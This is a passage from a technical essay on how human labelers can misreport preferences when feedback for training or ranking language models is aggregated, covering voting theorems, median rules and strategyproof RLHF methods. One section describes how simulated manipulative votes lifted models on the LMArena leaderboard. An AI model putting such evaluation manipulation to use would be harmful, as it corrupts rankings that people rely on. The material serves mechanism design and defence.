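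Suppose the five members compare four replies: a reserved one, a forthcoming one, a rambling one and an off-topic one. The three members who want a reserved model rank the replies in that order. The other two put the forthcoming reply first and the reserved one second, and otherwise agree. Each member always picks the reply they prefer from a pair, and each pick earns that reply one Borda point.

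| Reply | Points if all are honest | One member ranks "reserved" last | All five rank their main rival last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Forthcoming | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Rambling | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Off topic | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If everyone is honest, the reserved reply wins by a point. The member at 0.65 can change the result by falsely claiming to prefer both the rambling and the off-topic reply to the reserved one. Those two answers take two points from the reserved reply, so the forthcoming reply wins, even though it was in neither comparison.

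If all five members use this tactic, the rambling reply wins, although each of them ranks it third out of four. Mutual exaggeration under the Borda count can thus produce a result that nobody wanted, whereas under averaging the result still falls somewhere between the members' wishes.

People with intense minority preferences have the most to gain from lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants are well off and mildly prefer not to hear about a grant for low-income students. The poorer students need the information badly, but an honest comparison only records which reply they prefer, and the majority outvotes them. Ranking the majority's favourite reply last would be one of their few ways to make the strength of their preference count.

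### What a liar needs to know about the other votes

The member at 0.65 has to know that the contest is between the reserved and forthcoming replies and that the rambling one is far behind. If the rambling reply were close, the lie might make it win. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011) proves a general version of this point. A voter who knows everyone else's votes can often manipulate the Borda count, but for a voter who knows nothing about them, any lie that could do better than honesty could also do worse. The theorem concerns guarantees, so a lie could still help on average if the voter has a decent guess about the other votes.

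In large datasets, a very crude guess may be enough. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed language models. LMArena ranks the models with the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. The researchers added as many as 10,000 votes from a simulated manipulator to a public set of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. The manipulator voted for its favourite model whenever that model appeared, and otherwise for the worse of the two. Some models rose 15 places. A rise of two or three places often took less than 2% of the total votes.

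The manipulator didn't need to know the current standings, but did have to recognize the favourite. Fleisig and colleagues could identify models with public weights from their replies alone, with more than 80% precision. Labelers who want to promote a style, such as forthcoming answers, would have an easier job because the style is visible in the text. The researchers did not try any of this on the live site, but they cite evidence that voters have worked out similar tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

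A participant who can add options may not need to lie. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of the forthcoming reply to the four above. The two forthcoming members rank the copy second, ahead of the reserved reply, and the three reserved members rank it third. Even if everyone ranks honestly, the forthcoming reply now beats the reserved one 17 points to 16. On LMArena's data, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted some other models by up to 15 places. Schemes that let the public both propose and vote on principles should therefore merge near-duplicates before counting.

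### When the Borda result does not hold

The choice of pairs also affects the outcome. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a population in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If the data contain no comparisons between A and C, the fitted scores put A first, and the majority that prefers C to A has no effect. If participants are allowed to skip comparisons, they can create such gaps on purpose, so the designer should assign the pairs and check who skips many of them.

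The match with the Borda count also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat RLHF as equivalent to the Borda rule when training can move the model all the way to the highest-scoring reply. Developers usually penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, so winning the count has less effect on the model.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe conditions under which pooled comparisons give nobody a reason to lie. The conditions are that honest participants always pick the reply they prefer, users later ask the same mix of questions, and the deployed model reproduces the participants' choices in proportion instead of always giving the top-scoring reply. On average, each participant then fares as if the model answered every question by copying a randomly chosen participant. If the member at 0.65 falsely claimed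 to prefer an off-topic reply to a reserved one, the only effect would be more off-topic replies. When honest answers include some randomness, a smaller incentive to lie remains, because someone who would honestly pick a reply 73% of the time can gain by picking it every time.

A designer can check which case applies by sampling many replies to the same prompt from the trained model. If the replies vary roughly as the participants' choices did, ranking a rival last achieves little. If the model nearly always gives the top-scoring reply, the tactic can determine which reply everyone gets.

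## Know what no rule can guarantee

Averages, summed rewards, minimums and pairwise counts can all reward lying. When three or more outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences, few groups would accept any of the rules that never reward lying. Economists and philosophers proved this for elections in the 1970s, and researchers have since extended the result to AI training.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

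The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved the theorem independently. It covers every rule that meets three conditions:

- The rule picks a single winner from the participants' rankings and leaves nothing to chance.
- At least three outcomes can win. Options that appear on the ballot but can never win don't count.
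- Participants may hold and submit any ranking of the options.

Every such rule is either manipulable or dictatorial. A rule is manipulable if, for at least one combination of preferences, a participant gains by misreporting. It is dictatorial if the same participant always gets their favourite among the outcomes that can win. The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two replies, because only two outcomes are possible.

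A small example shows the idea of the proof. Ana and Ben must choose a formal, friendly or humorous tone for a shared chatbot. Each submits a ranking, and if both put the same tone first, it wins. For any ranking Ana submits, Ben has a menu of tones that he could bring about by varying his own ranking. Under a strategyproof rule, Ben must always get his favourite tone from this menu, since otherwise he would submit whatever ranking produced it. Ana's first choice is always on the menu, because Ben can get it by putting it first too.

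A menu of exactly two tones can give Ana a reason to misreport her preferences, even though it might seem to let her and Ben share power. Suppose Ana ranks the tones formal, friendly, humorous, and Ben's menu is formal and humorous. If Ben ranks them friendly, humorous, formal, he picks humorous because friendly isn't on the menu, and Ana gets her last choice. She would have done better to pretend that friendly was her favourite, because both would then have ranked it first.

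Now suppose Ben's menu is formal and friendly instead. If Ana swaps her last two choices and submits formal, humorous, friendly, the menu has to change, because the argument above rules out a menu that includes her third choice but not her second. Either friendly drops off the menu or all three tones are on it. If friendly drops off, Ana can gain by lying, because the swap stops Ben from getting friendly when she prefers formal. If all three are on it and Ana really prefers humorous to friendly, she can gain by making the reverse swap, which stops Ben from getting humorous.

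So Ben's menu must contain either one tone or all three. If it always contains one, that tone is Ana's favourite and Ana is a dictator. If it always contains all three, Ben is the dictator. If it contained one tone after some of Ana's rankings and three after others, Ana would again benefit from lying in some cases, because she could switch to a ranking that left Ben no choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the idea of menus to AI training. They prove that a scheme is strategyproof exactly when each participant faces a menu of model behaviours that depends only on the others' reports, and the developer deploys that participant's favourite from it. Few rules qualify, because the developer deploys a single result, which must be every participant's favourite from their own menu. Averaging does not qualify. In the group of five that shares a chatbot, the member whose ideal point is 0.65 can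 produce any setting from 0.26 to 0.46 by changing their report when the others are honest. That member's favourite on this menu is 0.46, but an honest report produces 0.39.

Scores, pairwise choices and written comments face the same limit as rankings. Gibbard's more general theorem applies to any procedure in which people's chosen actions determine an outcome without chance. If three or more outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, no such procedure can guarantee every participant a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences.

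### Rules that use chance

A designer can make a voting rule strategyproof by drawing lots, but Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes three ways to do this and calls all of them unattractive. The first draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third tosses a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

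If two options are drawn at random and the group votes between them, a voter can't gain by lying and may lose. A false ranking matters only if the draw produces a pair that the voter has put in the wrong order, and the voter then supports the option they like less. But this procedure can produce poor results. Suppose the five members use it to choose among the reserved, forthcoming, rambling and off-topic replies. Three members rank them in that order, and the other two differ only in putting the forthcoming reply ahead of the reserved one. The reserved reply wins half the time and the forthcoming one a third of the time. The rambling reply wins a sixth of the time, although all five members rank it third out of four.

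Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. In a unilateral rule, only one participant's ballot has any effect. In a duple rule, only two fixed options can ever win. If there are at least three options and the designer also requires that an option can't win when everyone ranks some other option above it, only lotteries over dictatorships remain. These rules draw a participant and adopt their favourite.

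Even a fair draw can leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose Ana values a formal tone at 1, a friendly one at 0.9 and a humorous one at 0, while Ben values humorous at 1, friendly at 0.9 and formal at 0. Drawing one of them at random and using that person's favorite tone gives each an average of 0.5, but the friendly tone would give each 0.9. Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule that never misses such an improvement must always follow the same person, a dictator.

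Adding a little chance does not help either. Gibbard's theorem covers rules that choose a set of winners by vote and draw lots only to break ties. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule that leaves little to chance and respects unanimous wishes is still either manipulable or dictatorial.

Gibbard's theorem on chance has an exception when participants can report indifference. A dictator might choose first, and a "prime henchman" would then choose among any options that tie for the dictator's first place. Neither can gain by lying, yet both have some influence. This could be useful in AI, since many participants won't care about much of what a model does. But the henchman has no influence on questions where everyone has a strict preference.

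Gibbard judges lotteries over these simpler rules "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". That seems too harsh for some AI systems. A town that draws lots over where to build a school gets only one result, but a chatbot answers many questions, so the effects of chance can even out across them.

### From elections to AI training

Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to limit what any strategyproof form of RLHF can achieve. They prove that with k participants, such a method can lose a share (k − 1)/k of the best possible social welfare. In other words, there are cases where

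welfare achieved ≤ (1/k) × best possible welfare

apart from a margin that can be as small as one likes. The limit is 50% with two participants, 20% with five and 1% with a hundred. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 states explicitly that this is a worst case.

The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate becomes a possible reply. Every reply has a feature that no other reply shares, so a participant can value each one independently. A participant values their favourite reply at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and all others at close to 0, though still in the order of their ranking.

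Now suppose that a strategyproof training method without chance always achieved clearly more than 1/k of the best welfare. The developer could use it to run elections by converting each ballot into these values, training the model and declaring its reply the winner. The resulting voting rule would have three properties:

1. It would be strategyproof. The values preserve each voter's ranking, so anyone who could gain by lying in the election could gain by lying to the training method.
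2. It would have no dictator. Suppose it always followed the first participant, whose favourite everyone else ranks last. Everyone else's favourite is the first participant's second choice. The dictator's favourite is worth 1 in total, and the alternative is worth almost k.
3. At least three replies could win. If all participants submit the same ranking, the method has to choose their first or second choice, because anything lower is worth almost nothing. With four or more replies, no two replies can satisfy this for every possible shared ranking.

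The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out any such voting rule, so no such training method exists.

In these elections, a dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare, because the dictator's favourite reply is worth 1 to the dictator and no reply can be worth more than k in total. Therefore, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a larger share of that welfare than letting one participant choose the reply.

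### Does the bound hold when the rule uses chance?

For rules that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an election in which each participant has a different favourite reply but all share the same second choice. A dictator never picks the shared reply. A duple rule can pick it only if it is one of the rule's two fixed options, which is unlikely when there are many possible replies. A lottery over such rules therefore achieves a total of about 1, whereas the shared reply would have given almost k.

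This part of the argument in the March 2025 preprint has a gap because it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship that adopts one person's first choice, while Gibbard's theorem allows other unilateral rules. For example, the developer could pick a participant at random and toss a coin between that person's first and second choices. Nobody gains by lying, because an honest ranking already puts their two favorite replies in the toss. With five participants in the preprint's election, this rule picks the shared reply half the time and achieves about 60% of the maximum welfare, three times the supposed limit.

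A different election closes the gap for rules that use only rankings and treat all replies alike. Each participant has 99 favourites that nobody else likes and ranks one shared reply 100th. Those 100 replies are each worth almost 1 to that participant, and the rest are worth almost nothing. A unilateral rule depends on only one participant's ranking. If it is strategyproof, it can't give that participant's 100th choice a better chance than any of the 99 above it, because the participant would then gain by swapping the two. The shared reply therefore wins at most 1% of the time. A duple rule can pick the shared reply only if it is one of the rule's two fixed options. Five participants have at least 496 replies to choose from, so if every pair is equally likely, the pair includes the shared reply less than 1% of the time. A lottery over both kinds of rule can't exceed 1% either. Five participants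 therefore get at most about 21% of the best possible welfare, and longer lists of favourites bring that limit closer to 20%.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the theorem on chance from rankings to any ballot with finitely many possible answers. A fixed series of pairwise choices is such a ballot, so the bound probably holds there too. Less is known about rules that use chance and let people report exactly how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has explicitly described all the strategyproof rules of this kind.

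### How much the bound matters in practice

The preferences in the proof are extreme, since each participant finds two replies excellent and the rest nearly worthless. The five members who share a chatbot disagree much less sharply. Suppose each values a setting at 1 minus its distance from their ideal point. The best setting, 0.25, is then worth 3.70 in total. The worst choice of dictator, the member at 0.85, still gives 2.70, or 73% of the best rather than 20%. The percentage depends on which outcome counts as zero, but the loss is moderate.

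The proof also assumes that participants could rank the replies in any order. Real replies share features, so someone who likes one detailed answer will usually like others. This makes many rankings unlikely, and a rule may take advantage of that.

A rule is manipulable if someone can gain by lying under even one combination of preferences. The theorems therefore don't show how often lying helps or how hard it is to find a lie that works. A designer has to judge these risks from what the participants know about one another's reports and how much they disagree.

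The bound compares strategyproof methods with the best welfare possible when the developer knows everyone's true preferences. A manipulable method may also fall far short of that once people lie, so the bound is not an argument for using one. When rewards are summed, for example, one liar can destroy nearly all of the welfare.

With more participants, exact strategyproofness can require a greater loss of welfare, while approximate strategyproofness becomes easier to achieve. With 1,000 participants, the bound falls to 0.1% of the best welfare. But one person in a group that large can barely move an average, so nobody could gain much by lying. An exactly strategyproof rule has to remove even this small gain, and the bound reflects the welfare that can be lost by doing so. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians that allows small gains from lying. If the data cover enough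 of the model's possible behaviour, the method's welfare approaches the best possible as the numbers of participants and answers grow.

### Several behaviours at once

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when preferences are single-peaked on a single scale, because some rankings can't occur. For example, nobody whose ideal point is 0.05 prefers 0.85 to 0.25. This restriction allows strategyproof rules in which several people affect the outcome, such as taking the median report. But developers usually have to set many behaviours together, and strategyproof rules are much scarcer when outcomes have two or more dimensions.

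The difficulty comes from preferences that interact. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to choose how readily a chatbot volunteers opinions, x, and how heavily it hedges them, y, both from 0 to 1. They take the median report on each setting separately. Ana's ideal is (0, 0), a chatbot that keeps its opinions to itself and doesn't hedge. If it does volunteer opinions, however, she wants them hedged. Her loss is

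x² + y² − 1.6xy

Ben reports (0.5, 0) and Carla reports (0.9, 0.6). If Ana is honest, the medians are 0.5 and 0, and her loss is 0.25. She can't bring x below 0.5, but she can report 0.4 for y, which moves the result to (0.5, 0.4) and reduces her loss to 0.09. Without the last term in her formula, she would have no reason to lie.

Kim Border and J. S. Jordan proved in 1983 that no rule can solve this problem in general. They studied preferences like Ana's, where the loss is a quadratic function of the distances from an ideal point. Medians work if each setting contributes to the loss separately, but if the settings may interact, even very slightly, every strategyproof rule that respects a unanimous ideal point is dictatorial.

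Lin Zhou extended the result in 1991 to any convex set of outcomes, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members, such as the ways to divide a fixed budget. A developer would face such a choice if a chatbot's replies had to stay under 200 words and participants disagreed about how to divide that space among the answer, the evidence and the warnings. Zhou found that, for quadratic preferences in general, any strategyproof rule whose possible outcomes span two or more dimensions is dictatorial.

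People's preferences about one behaviour of a language model probably often depend on another. How much they mind long replies may depend on how useful the detail is, and how much caution they want may depend on how specific the medical advice is. A developer who surveys people about each behaviour separately and combines the answers question by question can't assume that honesty is everyone's best strategy, even if the rule for each question is strategyproof.

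Asking in stages may help. If the developer settles x at 0.5, announces it and only then asks about y, Ana can honestly say she wants 0.4. But participants who foresee the later question may misreport on the earlier one to influence the later result. The designer can also look for interactions in advance by asking a few participants whether changing one setting would change their answer about another. Behaviours that don't interact can have separate votes.

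### Ways out

Each way around these theorems relaxes one of their conditions:

- **Restrict the preferences.** If everyone has single-peaked preferences on one scale, the median and related rules are strategyproof.
- **Accept a small gain.** The designer can settle for an approximately strategyproof rule.
- **Use chance.** Drawing a participant at random and following their wishes gives nobody a reason to lie, at some cost in welfare.
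- **Charge payments.** Participants who have to pay for the effect of their reports on others can lose more by exaggerating than they gain.
- **Give each group its own model.** People whose reports affect only a model shared with others who want the same thing have nobody to outbid, provided the model follows their reports faithfully.

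## Use a median, and check where it fails

When everyone has single-peaked preferences on one scale, the designer can set the model to the median report, the middle one when sorted. The five members who share a chatbot have ideal points of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85, so honest reports produce a setting of 0.25. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that nobody can do better under this rule by lying. This guarantee can fail if the designer averages several of the middle reports, rescales medians to fit a budget, or has to infer people's preferences from a few choices.

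### Why nobody gains by lying

For the member at 0.65, the other four reports are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.85. If the member reports a number between 0.15 and 0.25, that number becomes the median. Any higher report makes the median 0.25, and any lower one makes it 0.15. The member wants 0.65, so the best possible setting is 0.25, which an honest report already produces. In general, the others' reports fix a range of possible settings, and an honest report selects the point in that range closest to the participant's ideal. With single-peaked preferences, no other point in the range is better.

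The median is also group-strategyproof. Suppose some members coordinate and push the setting above 0.25. Three of the five members want 0.25 or less, so at least one of those three must have reported a value above 0.25. The new setting is further from that member's ideal. The same argument applies to a group that pushes the setting down.

Many members also lose nothing by lying. The member at 0.85 gets 0.25 whether they report 0.85, 1 or 0.3. A designer should therefore take some care when using the reports for something else, such as judging how divided the group is.

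In a divided group, the median gives the middle member a great deal of influence. Nobody's ideal lies between 0.25 and 0.65, so the member at 0.25 can produce any setting from 0.15 to 0.65, a range of 0.5 compared with 0.2 under averaging. This member has no reason to lie, but a careless answer would make the outcome much worse for the others, and so would an outsider with a fake account.

The median does not depend on how far away the other ideal points are. If the two members who want a forthcoming model both wanted 1, the setting would still be 0.25. The median still gives the lowest total loss when each member's loss equals the distance between the setting and their ideal. If loss grows faster than distance, a setting nearer the average of 0.39 would serve the group better.

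Medians also suit preferences better than facts. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers on a platform estimate the probability that one reply is better than another, and each probability has a correct value. Even if all the workers are honest, the median does worse than the most accurate worker, and the average shortfall doesn't shrink to zero over time because the median never gives that worker more weight.

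A median can reward misreporting when the number of reports is even. Suppose the member at 0.85 leaves. The middle two ideal points are then 0.15 and 0.25, and a common convention is to take their midpoint, 0.20. The member at 0.25 can report 0.35 and get exactly 0.25. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* and trace one remedy, adding a fictitious vote, to Moulin. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports also works.

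### Adding fixed votes

Moulin's fictitious vote belongs to a wider family of rules in which the designer adds n − 1 fixed votes to the n reports and takes the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. The designer must choose the fixed votes before anyone reports. Honesty remains a dominant strategy because the fixed votes affect each participant just as other people's reports do.

Moulin proved that this family contains every rule that asks each participant for an ideal point on one scale, is strategyproof, treats all participants alike, and never picks a setting that everyone would want to move in the same direction. A designer who accepts those requirements only has to decide where to put the fixed votes.

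For the five members, four fixed votes could go in these places:

| Fixed votes | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | Same as the ordinary median |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.40 | Same as averaging when everyone exaggerates |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.15 | The setting rises only as far as four of the five want |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | The setting leaves 0.5 only if four of the five want to move it the same way |

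With evenly spaced fixed votes, the outcome is 0.40 when members report honestly, the same as averaging produces when they exaggerate. Members have no reason to hide their ideal points from the developer, who would see only reports of 0 and 1 under averaging. A designer who likes the compromise that averaging produces can therefore get it from honest reports.

Fixed votes at 0.5 can also replace the prior of a cautious adapter. Under the cautious formula, a united group that wanted 0.7 had to report 0.9. With two fixed votes at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1, five members who all report 0.7 get 0.7, because they cast five of the nine votes. But this rule is cautious only when members disagree, and it doesn't reduce the risk that the five respondents are unrepresentative of a larger group.

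### Dropping extreme reports

Many organizations compromise between the average and the median by discarding the highest and lowest reports and averaging the rest, which statisticians call trimming. Louis and colleagues mention figure skating, which drops one score at each end, and the financial benchmarks LIBOR and EURIBOR, which drop the top and bottom quarters. People often assume that trimming makes exaggeration pointless.

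If all five members are honest, the rule drops 0.05 and 0.85 and averages the rest to get 0.35. If the member at 0.65 reports 1 instead, the rule drops the 1 and keeps the 0.85, which raises the setting to about 0.42. The table shows the most each member could gain by lying while the others are honest.

| Ideal point | Average | Average without the extremes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
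| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Trimming removes the incentive only for the two outermost members. The member at 0.25 gains more from lying than under a plain average, because each of the three remaining reports counts for a third of the result instead of a fifth.

Louis and colleagues prove that any trimming short of the full median leaves an incentive to misreport. They look for strong Nash equilibria because ordinary ones don't narrow down the outcome. If all five members report the same number, the rule discards any single different report, so any setting can be an ordinary equilibrium.

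In a strong equilibrium, members who want a lower setting report 0 and those who want a higher one report 1. If members on the low side were reporting anything above 0, they could lower their reports together and bring the setting down. The only exceptions are a member whose ideal equals the result, who may report something in between, and members whose reports the rule will discard anyway. If j members report 1 and the rule drops w reports from each end, the setting is

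(j − w) / (n − 2w)

For the five members, j is 2 and w is 1, so the setting is 1/3. The members still report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, as they would under a plain average. Most laboratory subjects also gave reports at the ends of the scale under both rules.

According to a second theorem by Louis and colleagues, the more reports the rule drops, the closer the equilibrium result comes to the median ideal point and the further it moves from the middle of the scale. In the example, the result goes from 0.40 with no trimming to 0.33 and then to 0.25 as the rule drops more reports. If members report honestly, the direction in which trimming moves the result depends on the group. For ideal points of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, honest reports give about 0.33 under the average, 0.22 after trimming and 0.30 under the median.

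A designer who worries about lying should therefore use the median rather than partial trimming, which discards information from honest reports and still leaves people a reason to exaggerate.

### Behaviours that share a budget

Suppose three members divide the space in a chatbot's replies among warnings, evidence and the answer. Each member reports three percentages that add up to 100. The medians of these percentages may not add up to 100. If the members report (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), every median is 50 and the total is 150.

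Rescaling the medians so that they fit is the obvious repair, but it can reward lying, as Puppe and Rollmann (2021) show in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. Their example is about spending on three public projects, and this section substitutes a chatbot.

| | Warnings | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1's ideal | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Member 2's ideal | 10 | 65 | 25 |
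| Member 3's ideal | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Member 4's ideal | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Member 5's ideal | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Medians if all are honest | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Result after rescaling | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| Medians if member 1 reports (35, 35, 30) | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Result after rescaling | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Member 1 gets exactly the split they want by reporting 30 for the answer instead of their true preference of 60. Their report is the median for the answer, so the medians now total 50 instead of 80. To bring the total to 100, the rule has to double every median instead of multiplying it by 1.25. Doubling gives 60 to the answer and 20 each to warnings and evidence.

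The lie also helps members 2 and 4 and hurts members 3 and 5. If each member's loss is the total number of percentage points by which the result differs from their ideal, the group's total loss is 284 with or without the lie. Finding such a lie requires knowing all the other reports and doing some arithmetic, and none of Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory subjects found one. Someone with a computer and a copy of the reports could find one easily.

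Puppe and Rollmann also identify a case in which nobody can gain by lying under rescaling, as long as the others are honest. If the same participant holds the median position on every item, the medians add up to 100 without any adjustment, but a designer can't count on having such a participant.

Puppe and Rollmann mention a different repair, which takes medians item by item and gives the last item whatever is left over. With three items and an odd number of members, the first two medians together can never exceed the budget. A majority asked for at least the median share of warnings, and a majority asked for at least the median share of evidence. At least one member belongs to both majorities, and that member's own report adds up to only 100.

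This rule is also strategyproof if a member's loss is the total number of percentage points by which the three shares differ from what they want. A lie can only move the shares for warnings or evidence further from what the liar wants. Each point of movement changes the answer's share by at most one point, so the liar can't gain more than they lose. The guarantee depends on members caring equally about the three shares. Someone who cares far more about the answer than about the warnings could understate their wish for warnings to increase the answer's share.

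The result also depends on which item gets the remainder. In the example, giving it to the answer produces 10% warnings, 10% evidence and 80% answer, while giving it to warnings produces 30% warnings, 10% evidence and 60% answer. The designer should choose the item before seeing any reports.

Many behaviours of a language model trade off against each other in this way even without an explicit budget. For example, a model that refuses a larger share of dangerous requests will usually also refuse a larger share of harmless ones. Before taking separate medians, the designer should check whether the model can deliver every combination of settings. If it can't, any adjustment that makes the medians feasible becomes part of the aggregation rule, and participants may be able to exploit it.

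### The geometric median

Even when the model can deliver every combination of features, taking the median for each feature separately may produce a combination nobody asked for. For example, three members might each want a chatbot to use two of three features (jokes, emojis and nicknames) but disagree about which two. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ideals are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The medians are (1, 1, 1), so the chatbot uses all three features at full strength. If members judge a result by its straight-line distance from their ideal, they would all prefer setting each feature to 2/3, because that result is about 0.82 from each ideal, while (1, 1, 1) is at a distance of 1.

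The geometric median would choose that setting. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports, and on a single scale it equals the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare it to a tug of war in which every participant pulls the result toward their report with equal force. Engineers often use it to combine data from many sources because no minority of participants can move it wherever they like.

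But with two or more behaviours, the geometric median is not strategyproof. In the simplest example by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three participants pull on the result and one of them is extremely far away. The three pulls balance only if they are 120 degrees apart. A liar can move the result along a straight line by changing their report, and the honest result is about 15% further from their ideal than the closest point on that line.

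El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that for any factor, however large, there is some group in which a participant can get that many times closer to their ideal by lying. The geometric median is therefore not even approximately strategyproof in this relative sense. Large gains are probably rare, because the extreme cases require the liar's ideal to be in a very precise place.

The median works better in large populations. If participants' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution over at least five dimensions, the possible gain from misreporting stays below a limit that the designer can calculate from the distribution. This limit is highest when people are much more divided about one behaviour than about the others. Liars then gain most by exaggerating their position on the divisive behaviour at the expense of everything else. If others do the same, the reports look even more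 divided and the incentive grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest stretching the scales before computing the median, so that participants have less influence over divisive behaviours and more over the rest.

Separate medians avoid this problem when members judge each behaviour on its own, including when they care about straight-line distance. The designer then has to choose between a rule that nobody can manipulate and one that may find better compromises. With five members, separate medians are probably the better choice because a single liar could change the result under the other rule.

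### Medians of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to pairwise choices between replies with an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed choices most probable.

As before, each participant gives a weight to every feature of a reply. With d features, k participants and n comparisons by each participant, the algorithm has four steps:

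1. Estimate each participant's weights from their comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that fit the participant's choices reasonably well. The set shrinks as n grows.
3. Pick one possible set of weights for each participant and take the median weight on every feature. Doing this for all possible picks produces a collection of candidate medians.
4. For each way the model could behave, find the candidate median that gives it the lowest score. Choose the behaviour whose lowest score is highest.

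The last step makes the algorithm pessimistic. It avoids behaviours that look good only if uncertain estimates turn out to be favourable.

The guarantee against lying holds only if the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting any other. The best behaviour then uses as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, so with perfect estimates the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Someone who likes warmth can't help their side by claiming to love it, and claiming to dislike it can only hurt them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof if participants could state their weights directly.

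People can benefit from lying when features trade off against each other. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a model that can give only the balanced reply (1/2, 1/2) or the cold one (3/4, 0) from the earlier example.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1 |
| Carla | 0.4 | 0 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With these medians, the balanced reply scores 0.4 and the cold one 0.3, so everyone gets the balanced reply. Ana slightly prefers the cold one, which is worth 0.75 to her, while the balanced one is worth 0.70. If she claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0. The balanced reply then scores 0.2, and the cold one wins. Ana gains 0.05, and the group's true total falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

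### What the guarantee is worth with few examples

Estimation errors can give participants a reason to lie even when the features are independent. Suppose a participant who mildly likes warmth is the median on that feature. With few comparisons, the data can't rule out that their weight is zero or below, so the pessimistic algorithm may make the model less warm. The participant can prevent this by pretending to like warmth strongly. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration is harmless because it never reverses the direction of anyone's true preference.

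They prove that, with high probability, the gain from any lie is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage factor κ is large if the participant's comparisons reveal little about some behaviour that the model could end up with. All possible behaviours count, including bad ones, because a lie might lead to any of them. Participants can't change κ through their answers, since it depends only on which pairs of replies they see. The designer should therefore choose the pairs and make sure that they vary on every feature.

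Without the constant, the logarithm and κ, the bound is √(d/n). The next table shows this value for 50 features and for 2.

| Comparisons per participant (n) | √(d/n) for d = 50 | √(d/n) for d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.83 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the value of any reply to a participant lies between −1 and 1, a participant can gain at most 2 by lying, so a bound of 1.83 rules out almost nothing. Including the missing constant makes the bound even weaker. In the proof from the March 2025 preprint, the estimation step alone multiplies the root by about 5 on this scale, so the bound is about 0.5 even with 5,000 comparisons.

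With 15 comparisons and 50 features, the guarantee is empty simply because 15 choices can't determine 50 weights. The data give no information about some combinations of features, and κ has no finite value for these combinations unless the developer adds an artificial correction. Few-shot methods typically use 15 to 50 examples, the range where the theorem offers the least protection. When the guarantee is empty, the theorem can't rule out that lying helps, but this doesn't show that it does in practice.

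Using fewer features helps. Meta reward modelling, one of the few-shot methods from 2026, adjusts only two weights per user, so the root is 0.20 with 50 comparisons. But a model with so few features can't account for many of the differences between participants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a bound on how far the result falls short of the best possible average utility. Up to constants, logarithms and a coverage factor, it is

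√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

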